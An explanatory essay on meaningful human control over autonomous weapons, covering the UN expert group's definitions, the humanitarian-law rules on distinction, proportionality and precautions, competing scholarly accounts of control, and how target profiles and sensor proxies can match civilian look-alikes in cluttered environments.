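# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and how it weakens in cluttered environments

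## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does its user not know?

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies have used such weapons to shoot down incoming missiles since the early 1980s. Meaningful human control requires that people know enough about the weapon's use, and have enough influence over it, to govern its effects and answer for them. This is easier on the open sea, where little besides the enemy produces the sensor readings that trigger the weapon. In a cluttered environment, such as a town or a busy road, control is harder because many people and objects that are unlawful to attack can produce similar readings.

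Clutter matters because it affects what the user knows when activating the weapon. The user is the person or people who plan, decide on and activate the weapon's use. Three attacks show how this knowledge can differ.

A soldier who fires a rifle chooses one person in one place, though the soldier may be wrong about who that person is. The bullet arrives almost at once. A crew that drops a guided bomb on chosen coordinates takes a somewhat larger risk, because a car may pull up while the bomb is falling. Still, the crew has chosen the place and, within narrow limits, the moment. The bomb corrects its own flight but cannot select among targets.

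The third attack is by the Harpy, an Israeli munition that Sari (2026) uses as an example in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Its operators launch it into an area they have defined, where it patrols for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks the source of any that match. No human confirms the strike. The operators know what kind of object the weapon will attack and roughly where. They don't know which radar will be transmitting, when or exactly where, or even whether there will be a strike.

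The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to strengthen the law that protects people in war, sees this gap as the central problem. According to its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, the user of such a weapon does not choose the specific target and probably cannot tell in advance what the weapon will hit, when, or where. The user also usually does not know who else will be near the target when the strike comes.

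The same weapon can make either the second attack or the third, depending on how its crew sets it. If the crew fires a missile that homes on radar emissions at one radar they have already located, the missile only refines its point of impact. If they widen the release settings so that it may strike any radar of that class within a search area, it begins to fall into the same category as the Harpy, as Sari notes.

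### From activation to engagement

The users of an autonomous weapon choose what class of thing to attack, and the area and period in which to attack it. They or the weapon's designers describe that class in a target profile, the set of sensor readings that makes the weapon treat something as a target. After they activate it, the weapon can select and strike targets without human help.

The weapon's sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals, and the weapon compares the readings with the profile. If several candidates match, it may also have to rank them. A match automatically triggers an engagement, which is one application of force against one target. The sequence ends there for a munition that carries its own warhead, but a gun can go back to sensing and fire again.

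The ICRC considers every such engagement an attack in the legal sense. It holds that the attack begins at activation because humans must assess whether an attack is lawful, and no step after activation requires a human to assess anything. The ICRC also objects to saying that the weapon "decides", since a person always makes the decision to launch it.

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy brought into service in 1980 and more than twenty other states later adopted. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during that cycle. The ICRC also counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari, like many governments, excludes them on the ground that a mine reacts to whatever disturbs it without comparing it with anything.

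Machine learning lets a weapon combine several streams of data and recognise targets in less orderly surroundings, so Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of targets and places. Machine learning can also make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, especially if the software keeps learning after activation.

Many military AI systems are not autonomous weapons. Project Maven, an American programme, uses computer vision to mark objects in video and satellite imagery for human analysts. It applies no force, and at least one human decision comes between its output and any strike.

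### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify these weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of sensing, selecting and striking. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon strikes only what a person has selected or approved. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and strikes without waiting for approval, but a supervisor watches and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene after activation.

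Only the first arrangement makes a weapon non-autonomous. A supervised weapon is still autonomous, because the strike goes ahead unless someone intervenes. The US Department of Defense makes much the same distinction. Its directive, which Sari quotes, reserves the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

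The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons in use today operate under real-time supervision by a human who can intervene. It adds that many are fixed in place, and that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in areas where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also reports that these practices are loosening as militaries invest in swarms, AI for targeting and weapons that search for targets.

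The loop terms are useful but coarse. They describe a mode of operation, and one weapon may have several modes. They also don't measure how much a supervisor can see or how many seconds remain to act on it.

### What counts as selecting a target

Governments have argued for years about the word "select", because it separates an autonomous weapon from a guided bomb. They meet in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It creates no treaty obligation, and in November the member states gave themselves two more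 years to develop an instrument whose legal form is still undecided, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The draft of June 2026 described such a system as one or more weapons integrated with other technology, which together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. Shortly before the adoption in September, the Chair read the group's understanding of the paragraph into the record, according to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript. On that understanding, the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation, so the test is what the system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. A munition sold mainly for strikes that an operator confirms therefore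 has the capability in question if it can find and attack targets without an operator.

The Chair then described an exception: the characterisation does not apply if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. His example was a particular formation that those people have identified. The exception does not cover a category or class of targets within which the system works out which objects to strike. It would therefore cover a commander who has found six tanks at a river crossing and sends munitions against those six, but not one who orders an attack on any tank of that type in the valley and leaves the weapon to select the tanks.

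The two halves of the text do not fit together perfectly, because a weapon's capability depends on its design, while who picked the target can change from one mission to the next. For example, a missile may be able to hunt for any radar in a valley, but its crew may fire it at one radar they have located. The Chair asked delegations to read the passages as a single package, which leaves some doubt about whether the missile counts as an autonomous weapon in that use. There is also a practical difficulty, because a seeker that matches only the type of vehicle cannot distinguish the six tanks from others of the same type that arrive after they leave.

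Sari explains why the verb "select" has caused so much trouble. To select is to choose among alternatives by some criterion, and in military practice selection covers the whole series of steps that narrow down the possible targets. Under NATO doctrine, political authorities first approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Staff then locate and describe candidates, check the intelligence, review whether each is a lawful target, rank those that pass and approve some of them for attack. Just before the strike, the unit carrying it out must confirm that the object in front of it is the approved target.

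An autonomous weapon could in principle handle all of target selection, but Sari considers that unrealistic for now because a deployed weapon lacks the computing power, the wider intelligence picture and the ability to judge how far a source can be trusted. A weapon sent against one preselected target doesn't select targets itself. The cases that matter lie between these two, where people specify a class of targets and the weapon finds members of that class. People still do part of the selection in these cases because they wrote the criteria.

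The GGE has repeatedly changed the wording of its definition. In 2019 the group spoke of identification, selection *or* engagement. By May 2025 the Chair had dropped "identify", on the view that "select" already included it, but the word was back by December. A definition that joins the three functions with "and" also covers fewer weapons than one that joins them with "or". Sari counts at least five meanings of "identify" in the debates, from detecting an object to judging that it is a lawful target. A sensor can detect an object, but whether any machine may judge a target's lawfulness is one of the main legal disputes about these weapons. Sari concludes that a definition should depend more on how the operator and the system divide the work than on the list of verbs. The Chair's contrast between a formation and a class largely does this.

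### The rules the user has to satisfy

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. It places its duties on the people who use the weapon. Three of its rules matter most here.

*Distinction* means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection only if they take a direct part in the fighting, and only for as long as they do. Fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering are also protected, and a fighter's status can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands, and another who is about to shoulder one and fire. The two movements may look alike in sensor readings. Human observers have no agreed code for surrender either. Belgium and France take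 a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

For objects the law sets a test with two parts. The object must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. An object can make that contribution in four ways:

- by its nature, as a tank, a military radar or a warship does;
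- by its use, like a hotel that currently houses troops;
- by its purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it, like a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross;
- by its location, like a hill that commands a road.

The first of these is by far the safest for an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to ordinary service before the strike. The bus was a lawful target while the soldiers were using it and is a civilian object afterwards, though its shape, heat and speed may not have changed. A tank's status is far less likely to change, and fewer civilian objects resemble one. Even so, the test of military advantage and the other two rules also apply to tanks.

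*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker has to make this comparison beforehand, but the user of a Harpy-like weapon is uncertain about both the harm and the advantage. The radar the weapon strikes may stand on an empty ridge or beside a block of flats, and destroying it may be worth a great deal at first but very little once the air campaign has moved elsewhere.

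The rules on *precautions in attack* require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. If another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, these rules may oblige the attacker to use it.

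Users of an autonomous weapon must verify its targets, but no specific target has been chosen when they activate it. The ICRC holds that, before activation, users must assess every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its use, and be satisfied that all of them would be lawful. It accepts that this is possible only under tight restrictions on targets, place and time. Sari disagrees about when the duty to verify ends. He argues that verification concerns the actual person or object the weapon is about to strike, so the user cannot complete it at activation, and the duty continues until that person or object has been identified. The proportionality judgement depends on verification, so it cannot be completed at activation either.

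Both positions accept that when users activate the weapon, they know the description it will match but not which particular object it will strike. The dispute may have little practical effect for a weapon that attacks warships in a closed stretch of sea, since almost anything that fits the description will be a lawful target. It matters a great deal for buses on a road, because Sari holds that something has to check the individual bus after the last human decision, and the weapon may be the only thing there to do it.

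## What does meaningful human control require?

Meaningful human control limits how far the objects a weapon strikes may differ from the description its users know when they activate it. The phrase goes back to Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British government policy. In March 2012, Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its paper made the ban part of a broader argument that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

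The word "individual" matters because an army may control a campaign firmly and still not know what one of its weapons will hit in the next hour. According to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), the 2013 paper set three requirements. First, the people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects there. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

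The phrase caught on after the organisation used it in a briefing paper for a UN meeting of experts in May 2014. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) treats that paper as the first influential use. Part of the phrase's appeal was diplomatic. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) observes that it let governments set aside the dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins, and ask instead how much control people should keep over weapons in general. Many governments supported the idea, though some preferred other words, such as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Few said what the idea would require of a particular weapon.

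### What the main accounts ask for

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, wrote for the diplomats in Geneva. Moyes was then managing partner of Article 36. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not have control in any substantive sense. They then ask what gives people control over technology of any kind, and name four elements:

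- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the operation and function of the technology, and the context of use;
- timely human action and a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes conclude that commanders will generally be less able to predict outcomes if the weapon is less predictable, the environment more complex, the area wider or the operation longer. A seeker that behaves identically in every test can still produce different results in an empty strait and a fishing port. Their element of timely intervention is loose, since "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process may intervene where a human would be too slow.

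Horowitz and Scharre start from the weapons that armed forces already use. They ask why it seems natural to say that soldiers entering a building, fighter pilots, naval crews and missile defence operators are in control. They contrast these people with someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but with no idea what it will do. Their account of meaningful human control has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

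These components don't include the ability to recall the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre think trained operators can control a missile they cannot recall, provided they understand its limits and how it will behave in a given environment. Roff and Moyes want human intervention to be at least possible. This difference matters far more for a munition that searches for hours than for a missile that arrives in seconds.

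*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on the idea of "guidance control" from the debate about free will and sets two conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* requires that the system respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. *Tracing* requires that the system's actions be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it.

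Tracking differs most from the everyday idea of control, which is closer to holding a steering wheel. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), it depends mainly on how far the system's behaviour matches, and changes with, the reasons and intentions of the people in charge of it, rather than on how much they physically cause the system to do. Once the soldiers have left the bus in the earlier example and it has gone back to carrying passengers, there is a decisive reason to spare it. A weapon that matches only shape, heat and speed cannot respond to that reason. Unless someone else in the system responds in time, the weapon fails the tracking condition, even if an engineer understands perfectly how it works.

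The condition does not specify whose reasons count, or which ones. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study about software that advises physicians, applies the same account and notes that someone must settle this first. In war, a commander may have a reason to strike quickly while a civilian nearby has a reason to want delay. A weapon that tracked only the commander's wishes could follow them exactly and still carry out an unlawful attack, which is presumably why the condition refers to moral reasons.

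Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard of human control for all weapons. They start from three roles they assign to humans. Humans must catch failures that would otherwise lead to attacks on civilians or excessive harm to them. Humans must also be in a position where criminal law can hold someone responsible for a violation. Finally, humans, not machines, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy combatants.

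How much control it takes to fill these roles depends on three sets of facts. One is what the mission is: attack or defence, against people or against unoccupied objects, planned in advance or against whatever turns up. Another is where the weapon operates, and above all whether civilians are present. The last is how the weapon works, since loitering, learned behaviour and swarming all make it harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini would write rules that go from these facts to one of five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

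1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets under a supervisor who can override it and abort the attack.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

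The two strictest levels apply by default, but states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Human approval of the program's selections might be enough for a weapon that attacks people in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present, because the person could still check whether someone was wounded or surrendering. Supervision might be enough for a purely defensive system that fires only at objects, such as a ship's gun used against missiles. Under this proposal, the fifth level is incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on area and time are so tight that a person still reliably chooses the target. It remains disputed how far limits set before launch can serve as control.

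Their scheme treats a shipboard gun and a loitering munition over a town differently even though both are autonomous, which no single formula does well. But because every exception needs international agreement, one reluctant group of states could keep a harmless system under the strict default, and states that disliked the default could decline to join.

The four accounts all connect control with responsibility, but a court may be unable to punish the person who controlled an attack. Horowitz and Scharre argue that informed decisions keep commanders legally accountable. Crootof describes a counterexample in which a trained operator makes an informed decision to use a well-tested and largely predictable weapon, and the weapon nonetheless does something that amounts to a serious violation. It is clear who was in charge, but no one acted wilfully, and on her reading international criminal law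 cannot convict anyone who did not. She would make states pay for such harms. Roff and Moyes suggest instead that lawmakers could refine the responsibilities of commanders with notions such as recklessness or strict liability.

### Movements, choice of target and effects

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, notes that states and commentators agree on the need for human control but disagree about whether it applies to the weapon itself, to its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or to each individual attack. It helps to consider the weapon's movements, choice of target and effects separately, because a person can control one without controlling the others.

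An operator who steers a missile by hand through the window of a house has a great deal of control over its movements. But if the operator does not know who is inside, steering does not help them control whom the missile kills. The crew of a guided bomb do not steer it after release, but they may know very well what it will destroy.

Control over the choice of target is also neither necessary nor sufficient for control over effects. A ship's defensive gun selects which incoming missile to fire at, but on an empty sea the crew can predict what it will hit and what else it could harm. A person who approves every target from a thumbnail image that doesn't show the surrounding street may be unable to predict what any of the strikes will do.

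During the GGE's session of 31 August to 4 September 2026, the ICRC said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. According to the automatic, unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC said that Switzerland, Ireland, France and others had made the same point that morning. It said this follows from existing law, which requires users to be able to "anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons".

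There is a good legal reason to focus on effects, because the rules of distinction and proportionality concern whom and what an attack targets and the harm it does, whether the weapon flies itself or a person steers it. The ICRC therefore drops a requirement that guided weapons could not have met. It also adds a requirement that human approval rest on some knowledge of the surroundings.

The words "a specific attack" mean that a user cannot rely on a weapon's average performance. A weapon that performed well over a whole campaign may still have been out of its user's control when it struck a market. This requirement gives less protection the larger a single attack is allowed to be. Roff and Moyes point out that the law sets no precise limit on how many objects an attack may include, how far apart they may be or how long it may last. If a week of strikes across a province counted as one attack,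 a commander could claim to control it while knowing almost nothing about any of the strikes. They therefore want humans to make legal judgements about each attack, at the tactical level, and say that a weapon should not go from one attack to another without a human order.

Participants in the United Nations group disagreed over whether control is a legal requirement in its own right. Israel said it is not, and described judgement and control as possible means of complying with IHL. Horowitz and Scharre had described the same division in 2015. Some people see meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps users obey existing law. Others take the stronger view that a weapon without such control would be unlawful even if it satisfied every existing rule. The ICRC's argument from effects needs only the weaker view, so someone who rejects any new rule can still accept the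 argument.

### Can the user anticipate, direct and limit the effects?

The ICRC's three verbs can serve as a working test of a particular attack. The ICRC did not specify a threshold for each verb, but the GGE discussion and the four accounts make their meaning clear enough to apply.

To *anticipate* the effects, the user must be able to form a well-founded expectation, before activating the weapon, of what it may strike and who else it may harm. The prediction need not be perfect, so an unlucky outcome does not prove that control was missing. Singapore pointed out to the United Nations group that IHL is forward-looking, and that the ICRC's own commentaries assess a weapon's effects by its normal or expected use. Canada suggested referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate.

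Users can lose control over what a weapon does if they have a poor understanding of the place where it is used. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain this with a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. On his definition, commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not come about without that order. To rely on this, commanders must be confident that the actual battlefield matches their understanding of it in every respect that matters. In cluttered and unstructured settings, that understanding is incomplete and soon out of date. For example, a commander may order an attack on a mobile radar, expecting it to be on an empty hillside, but the enemy crew may drive it to the side of a school while the munition is searching for it.

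To *direct* the effects, the user must be able to apply force to the things they mean to attack and not to others. They can do this by naming a single object, and naming a class may also work if they intend to hit every member of that class in that place. A commander who wants to stop buses that carry troops, but can only set the weapon to look for buses, cannot direct the effects because the weapon cannot distinguish troop-carrying buses from other buses. The ICRC's test is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by tracking, but it concerns the user's ability rather than the system's behaviour.

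To *limit* the effects, the user must be able to keep them within the bounds set by their own judgement, for instance by confining the weapon to an area, restricting what it may do or stopping it. The delegates disagreed about how long this ability must last. One proposal would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant control and was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway took the proposal to mean only that when the law requires a judgement, a person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment.

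Pakistan told the United Nations group that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. A commander may study the intelligence and consult lawyers, and still be unable to restrain the weapon once it is in the air. The three questions are about capacity, so even a conscientious user can fail them.

Strength in one part of meaningful human control does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose a commander knows from trials that a weapon will mistake one ambulance in twenty for a military truck. The commander can anticipate the harm quite well, but without some way to keep the weapon away from ambulances, that knowledge is mainly a reason not to launch it. Being able to decline to launch is not sufficient control, because that option exists for every weapon.

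### The F-16 pilot and the unseen compound

Any test of meaningful human control should also give a sensible answer for ordinary weapons. Ekelhof describes a hard case in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's law blog that states her own views. She bases it on research with more than fifty practitioners. An F-16 pilot is to attack a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation. The strike is planned in advance and involves no autonomous weapons.

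Before take-off, the pilot receives a package that describes the compound, gives its coordinates and the intended points of impact, and recommends the number and type of weapons. It also includes an estimate that harm to civilians will be low if the crew follows the prescribed precautions, and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain at night.

The pilot then flies towards the preprogrammed coordinates until the bombs are within range. Normally the pilot would try to confirm the target, but in this weather there is typically nothing to see, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and on the people who validated the target earlier. Tracking is trivial because a compound does not move. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already examined the legal questions, and since the expected harm to civilians is low, the pilot may be free to strike without further approval in flight.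 The aircraft's computer displays a recommended moment for release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bombs guide themselves to the target. Even afterwards, the military may be able to confirm only that the bombs hit the right spot, not what damage they did.

The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point in the flight. Ekelhof's post gives the case both against and for calling this meaningful control. The pilot presses a switch when a computer prompts it, which looks very much like the button-pressing that Roff and Moyes refuse to call control. But the pilot also expects a particular weapon to have a particular effect on a known target, and has been told enough to regard the strike as lawful.

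The three-part test gives a clearer answer when it is applied to everyone who counts as the user, including the pilot. On their own, the pilots in such missions do poorly. They can anticipate the effects only by trusting the package, and can limit them only by withholding the bombs, which the cloud gives them no new reason to do. As a group, the users know what the compound is and have estimated who might be hurt. They direct the force by choosing the points of impact, and limit it through their choice of bomb and precautions. The group does well on all three questions. Its one weakness is that nobody involved will know if a family takes shelter in the compound after the last look at it.

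Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people, and sometimes technologies, at different stages of targeting. One should therefore ask how the military organisation as a whole secures control, and whether the pilot controls the weapon may be the wrong question. In support, she observes in her longer study that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. She also argues there that autonomous technology could reduce human control over the process, but need not, and might even improve it by helping people better understand the situation.

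Roff and Moyes had already argued against a broad version of this idea. In their view, orders from a human at the operational or strategic level are not enough to establish control over what happens below. Taken literally, this would count against the F-16 mission too, because the staff who validated the compound worked at the operational level and the pilot made no legal assessment. But the legal rule they rely on places the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the staff who planned the attack on this compound. Their argument does exclude a general order, given far from the event, under which no human plans or decides upon the particular attack.

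Perhaps the F-16 mission shows instead that the usual benchmark is too lenient. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed a much stricter one. A commander would need full awareness of the target area and the ability to react to any change since the attack was planned. The commander would also have to think actively about the attack, have time to deliberate, and be able to suspend or abort it quickly. The F-16 pilot fails at least the awareness requirement, and planners on the ground can't make up for that if no one is watching the compound.

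Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without full awareness of the target area since the catapult, and that a stone cannot be called back once it is thrown. They count at least thirty countries with supervised autonomous defences against missiles, rockets and aircraft, and these systems have been in service for decades without much controversy. A definition that rules out most existing weapons will not win support from states, and it does not identify what is new about autonomy.

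Their second point is stronger than the first. A practice's age and wide use show what armed forces have tolerated, and Roff and Moyes leave open how far current practice should set the standard. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require more human control over an autonomous weapon than the F-16 mission provides. They would have an operator confirm, even for a target that people selected during planning, that nothing has changed on the ground that affects whether the strike is lawful, which the pilot above the clouds cannot do.

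But whichever benchmark is used, the mission differs from an autonomous attack because someone looked at the compound and judged that it was a military objective. Other people found out, or could have found out, whatever the pilot doesn't know about it. When a Harpy-like weapon is launched to search an area, no one in the organisation knows which radar it will strike or what stands beside it. Dividing the work among more people doesn't supply that knowledge, because it only shares what someone already knows. Ekelhof's case therefore shows that control need not sit with the person who pulls the trigger, but it gives little support to the idea that a large enough staff can control an attack whose target no one has identified.

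### Is the phrase too vague for law?

The most persistent complaint about meaningful human control is that it can mean almost anything. Crootof imagines three states that all endorse it. The first requires informed human approval of every action, the second requires only a supervisor who can veto, and the third considers writing the program sufficient control. Several states told a UN expert meeting in 2015 that the concept was too vague, subjective and unclear to add much. Horowitz and Scharre, who want to preserve the concept, warn that without a clear definition it risks becoming an "empty platitude" that only appears to settle the problem. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still describes it as relatively vague and contested in the legal domain.

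Breaking the phrase into components helps only to a limited extent. As Crootof says of Horowitz and Scharre's version, states would stop arguing about "meaningful" and start arguing about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper". The test used here has the same problem, because people can disagree about how well founded an expectation must be to count as anticipation. But it does at least replace a question about the meaning of a word with questions that one can investigate for a given weapon and place, such as what else the weapon might strike there.

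Crootof defends vagueness as useful, especially in rules about new technology. States often find it easier to agree on a principle first and work out its content later, and a flexible term can exclude the extremes while leaving room for machines not yet designed. The law of weapons already works this way. It forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and those that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. These phrases are imprecise, but they settle the clear cases, and states work out the rest through practice, including the legal reviews they must carry out on new weapons.

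Her example also shows a drawback of a flexible standard. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already unlawful because they were inherently indiscriminate. The United States answered that mines which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time were not unlawful as such. The general standard was compatible with both positions, and states that wanted anti-personnel mines banned negotiated a separate treaty. Autonomous weapons in towns and on busy roads are also neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful, and a flexible standard gives the least guidance in such cases.

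Roff and Moyes defend the phrase differently. They argue that "meaningful" mainly marks work that states have yet to do, and that diplomats who focus on the adjective miss the point. They add that the obvious alternative, requiring users to comply with existing law, is less firm than it sounds. If the technology makes it normal to treat ever larger operations as a single attack, the law will require less human judgement even if its wording stays the same. A requirement of human control is supposed to counter this.

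Even a flexible standard needs limits on how it is interpreted, and Crootof proposes that the existing rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions serve as a minimum. Suppose a commander can attack with a precision-guided munition or send a piloted bomber. The bomber may seem to keep a human closer to the attack, but the munition may be more accurate and put fewer civilians and no aircrew at risk. Crootof would reject any definition of control that favoured the bomber if that put soldiers and civilians in greater danger.

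Amoroso and Tamburrini also want to prevent unlawful harm, so they could accept much of this, but not that the comparison of risks settles everything. One of the three roles they give to humans is to take the decisions that affect people's lives. This role rests on the dignity of those people, including enemy soldiers who are lawful targets, so a machine could not fill it even if it made fewer mistakes than a pilot. If control matters only because it protects people, better sensors could eventually justify less of it, but if Amoroso and Tamburrini are right, greater accuracy alone could not.

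## How does the weapon recognise a target?

An autonomous weapon recognises a target by matching sensor readings to a target profile. Whether something is a lawful target depends partly on facts that no sensor picks up, so better sensors can protect civilians only as far as lawfulness can be measured.

A discussion paper on these profiles, written by Richard Moyes for Article 36 in August 2019, divides weapons into two broad groups. People aim a rifle, a shell or an ordinary bomb at a "where and when", because they judge that the target is there at that moment. They aim a mine or a missile-defence gun at a "what", so the weapon needs a description of its target.

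A pressure mine shows the process in its simplest form. Its plate is the sensor. If something heavier than about 10 kilograms presses on the plate, a spring gives way and the mine explodes. The profile is "heavier than 10 kilograms", which the engineers set by choosing the stiffness of the spring. A missile-defence gun follows the same steps electronically, using a radar signature instead of a weight.

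The mine's designers wanted to hit enemy soldiers, but a spring responds only to force, so they used weight as a *proxy indicator*, a measurable sign that stands in for being a lawful target. Children, farmers and cattle also weigh more than 10 kilograms, which makes them *look-alikes*, people or objects that can match the profile but are unlawful to attack.

Article 36 draws the things people intend to attack and the things that match a weapon's target profile as two overlapping sets. The sets nearly coincide if a weapon responds only to the sound of particular enemy ships, but they overlap little for the mine. If engineers raise the mine's threshold to 150 kilograms, they get an anti-vehicle mine, which a person on foot will not normally set off but a loaded farm cart still will. Diplomats have already argued about such profiles, out of concern that sensitive fuzes, and devices that set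 off an anti-vehicle mine when someone handles it, would make these mines respond to people.

A very narrow profile makes the weapon fail to recognise real targets whose readings differ slightly from the stored pattern, but a crude one matches more look-alikes. Article 36 accepts that a weapon with a crude profile may still be usable if its users control more strictly where it operates.

### What the sensors respond to

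The main proxy indicators differ in what else can produce the same reading.

| Proxy indicator | What the weapon measures | What its users usually want to hit | What else can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Pressure on a plate | Soldiers or vehicles | Civilians and animals, or civilian vehicles if the threshold is high |
| Heat | Infrared radiation from an engine, or the outline of the warm area | Armoured vehicles | Buses, lorries and tractors with their engines running |
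| Magnetic field | The disturbance that a large mass of steel causes | Warships or tanks | Merchant ships and heavy lorries |
| Radar emission | The frequency and pulse pattern of a transmission | Air-defence radars | A neutral or civilian radar with a similar signal |
| Shape | The outline or dimensions in a camera, laser or radar image | A type of vehicle | Civilian vehicles of similar build |
| Learned image features | Patterns that software extracted from labelled pictures | Whatever the designers labelled as a target | Anything with similar patterns, including things that look different to people |

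Some torpedoes use another indicator, sound. Designers can also combine indicators. A munition that requires both a hot engine and the outline of a tank will ignore most buses, while one that requires only a hot engine would attack them. However, the combination also gives the enemy two ways to escape, because the munition will ignore a tank if its engine is cold or a tarpaulin hides its outline.

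Learned image features differ from the other indicators because nobody writes the profile down. Engineers can say what a 10-kilogram threshold means and list things that exceed it. With machine learning, they supply labelled examples and the software finds patterns that separate one label from another.

### Misreading an object and misjudging its status

A weapon can strike the wrong thing either because it misidentifies an object, such as a tractor it classifies as a tank, or because it identifies the object correctly but the identification does not settle whether an attack is lawful. In the earlier example of the bus that carried soldiers an hour ago, the weapon correctly identified the bus. The error was in the target profile, which treats any bus of that type as full of soldiers.

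The ICRC makes a similar separation in its position paper. It holds that a weapon's performance depends on whether the target profile meets the legal definition of a military objective, and also on sensor accuracy, software reliability and strike accuracy. Engineers can improve the last three without affecting the first. The ICRC's example is a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape, and even a perfect sensor would match both to the target profile.

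Better sensors mostly reduce misreadings. A sharper camera or a second sensor can distinguish a tractor from a tank when a crude heat seeker would confuse the two. Better sensors can also help with some problems of status, because status is sometimes visible. A camera may detect a machine gun on the back of a truck, for example, and a designer can add that feature to the target profile.

Some of the facts that determine whether an object is a lawful target cannot be detected in the scene. A bridge would be a lawful target if enemy troops intended to cross it, but an image of the bridge does not show their intention. An old tank on display in a town square looks like a lawful target, though destroying it would bring no military advantage. The weapon would need information about the object's purpose and the state of the campaign, which a clearer image would not provide.

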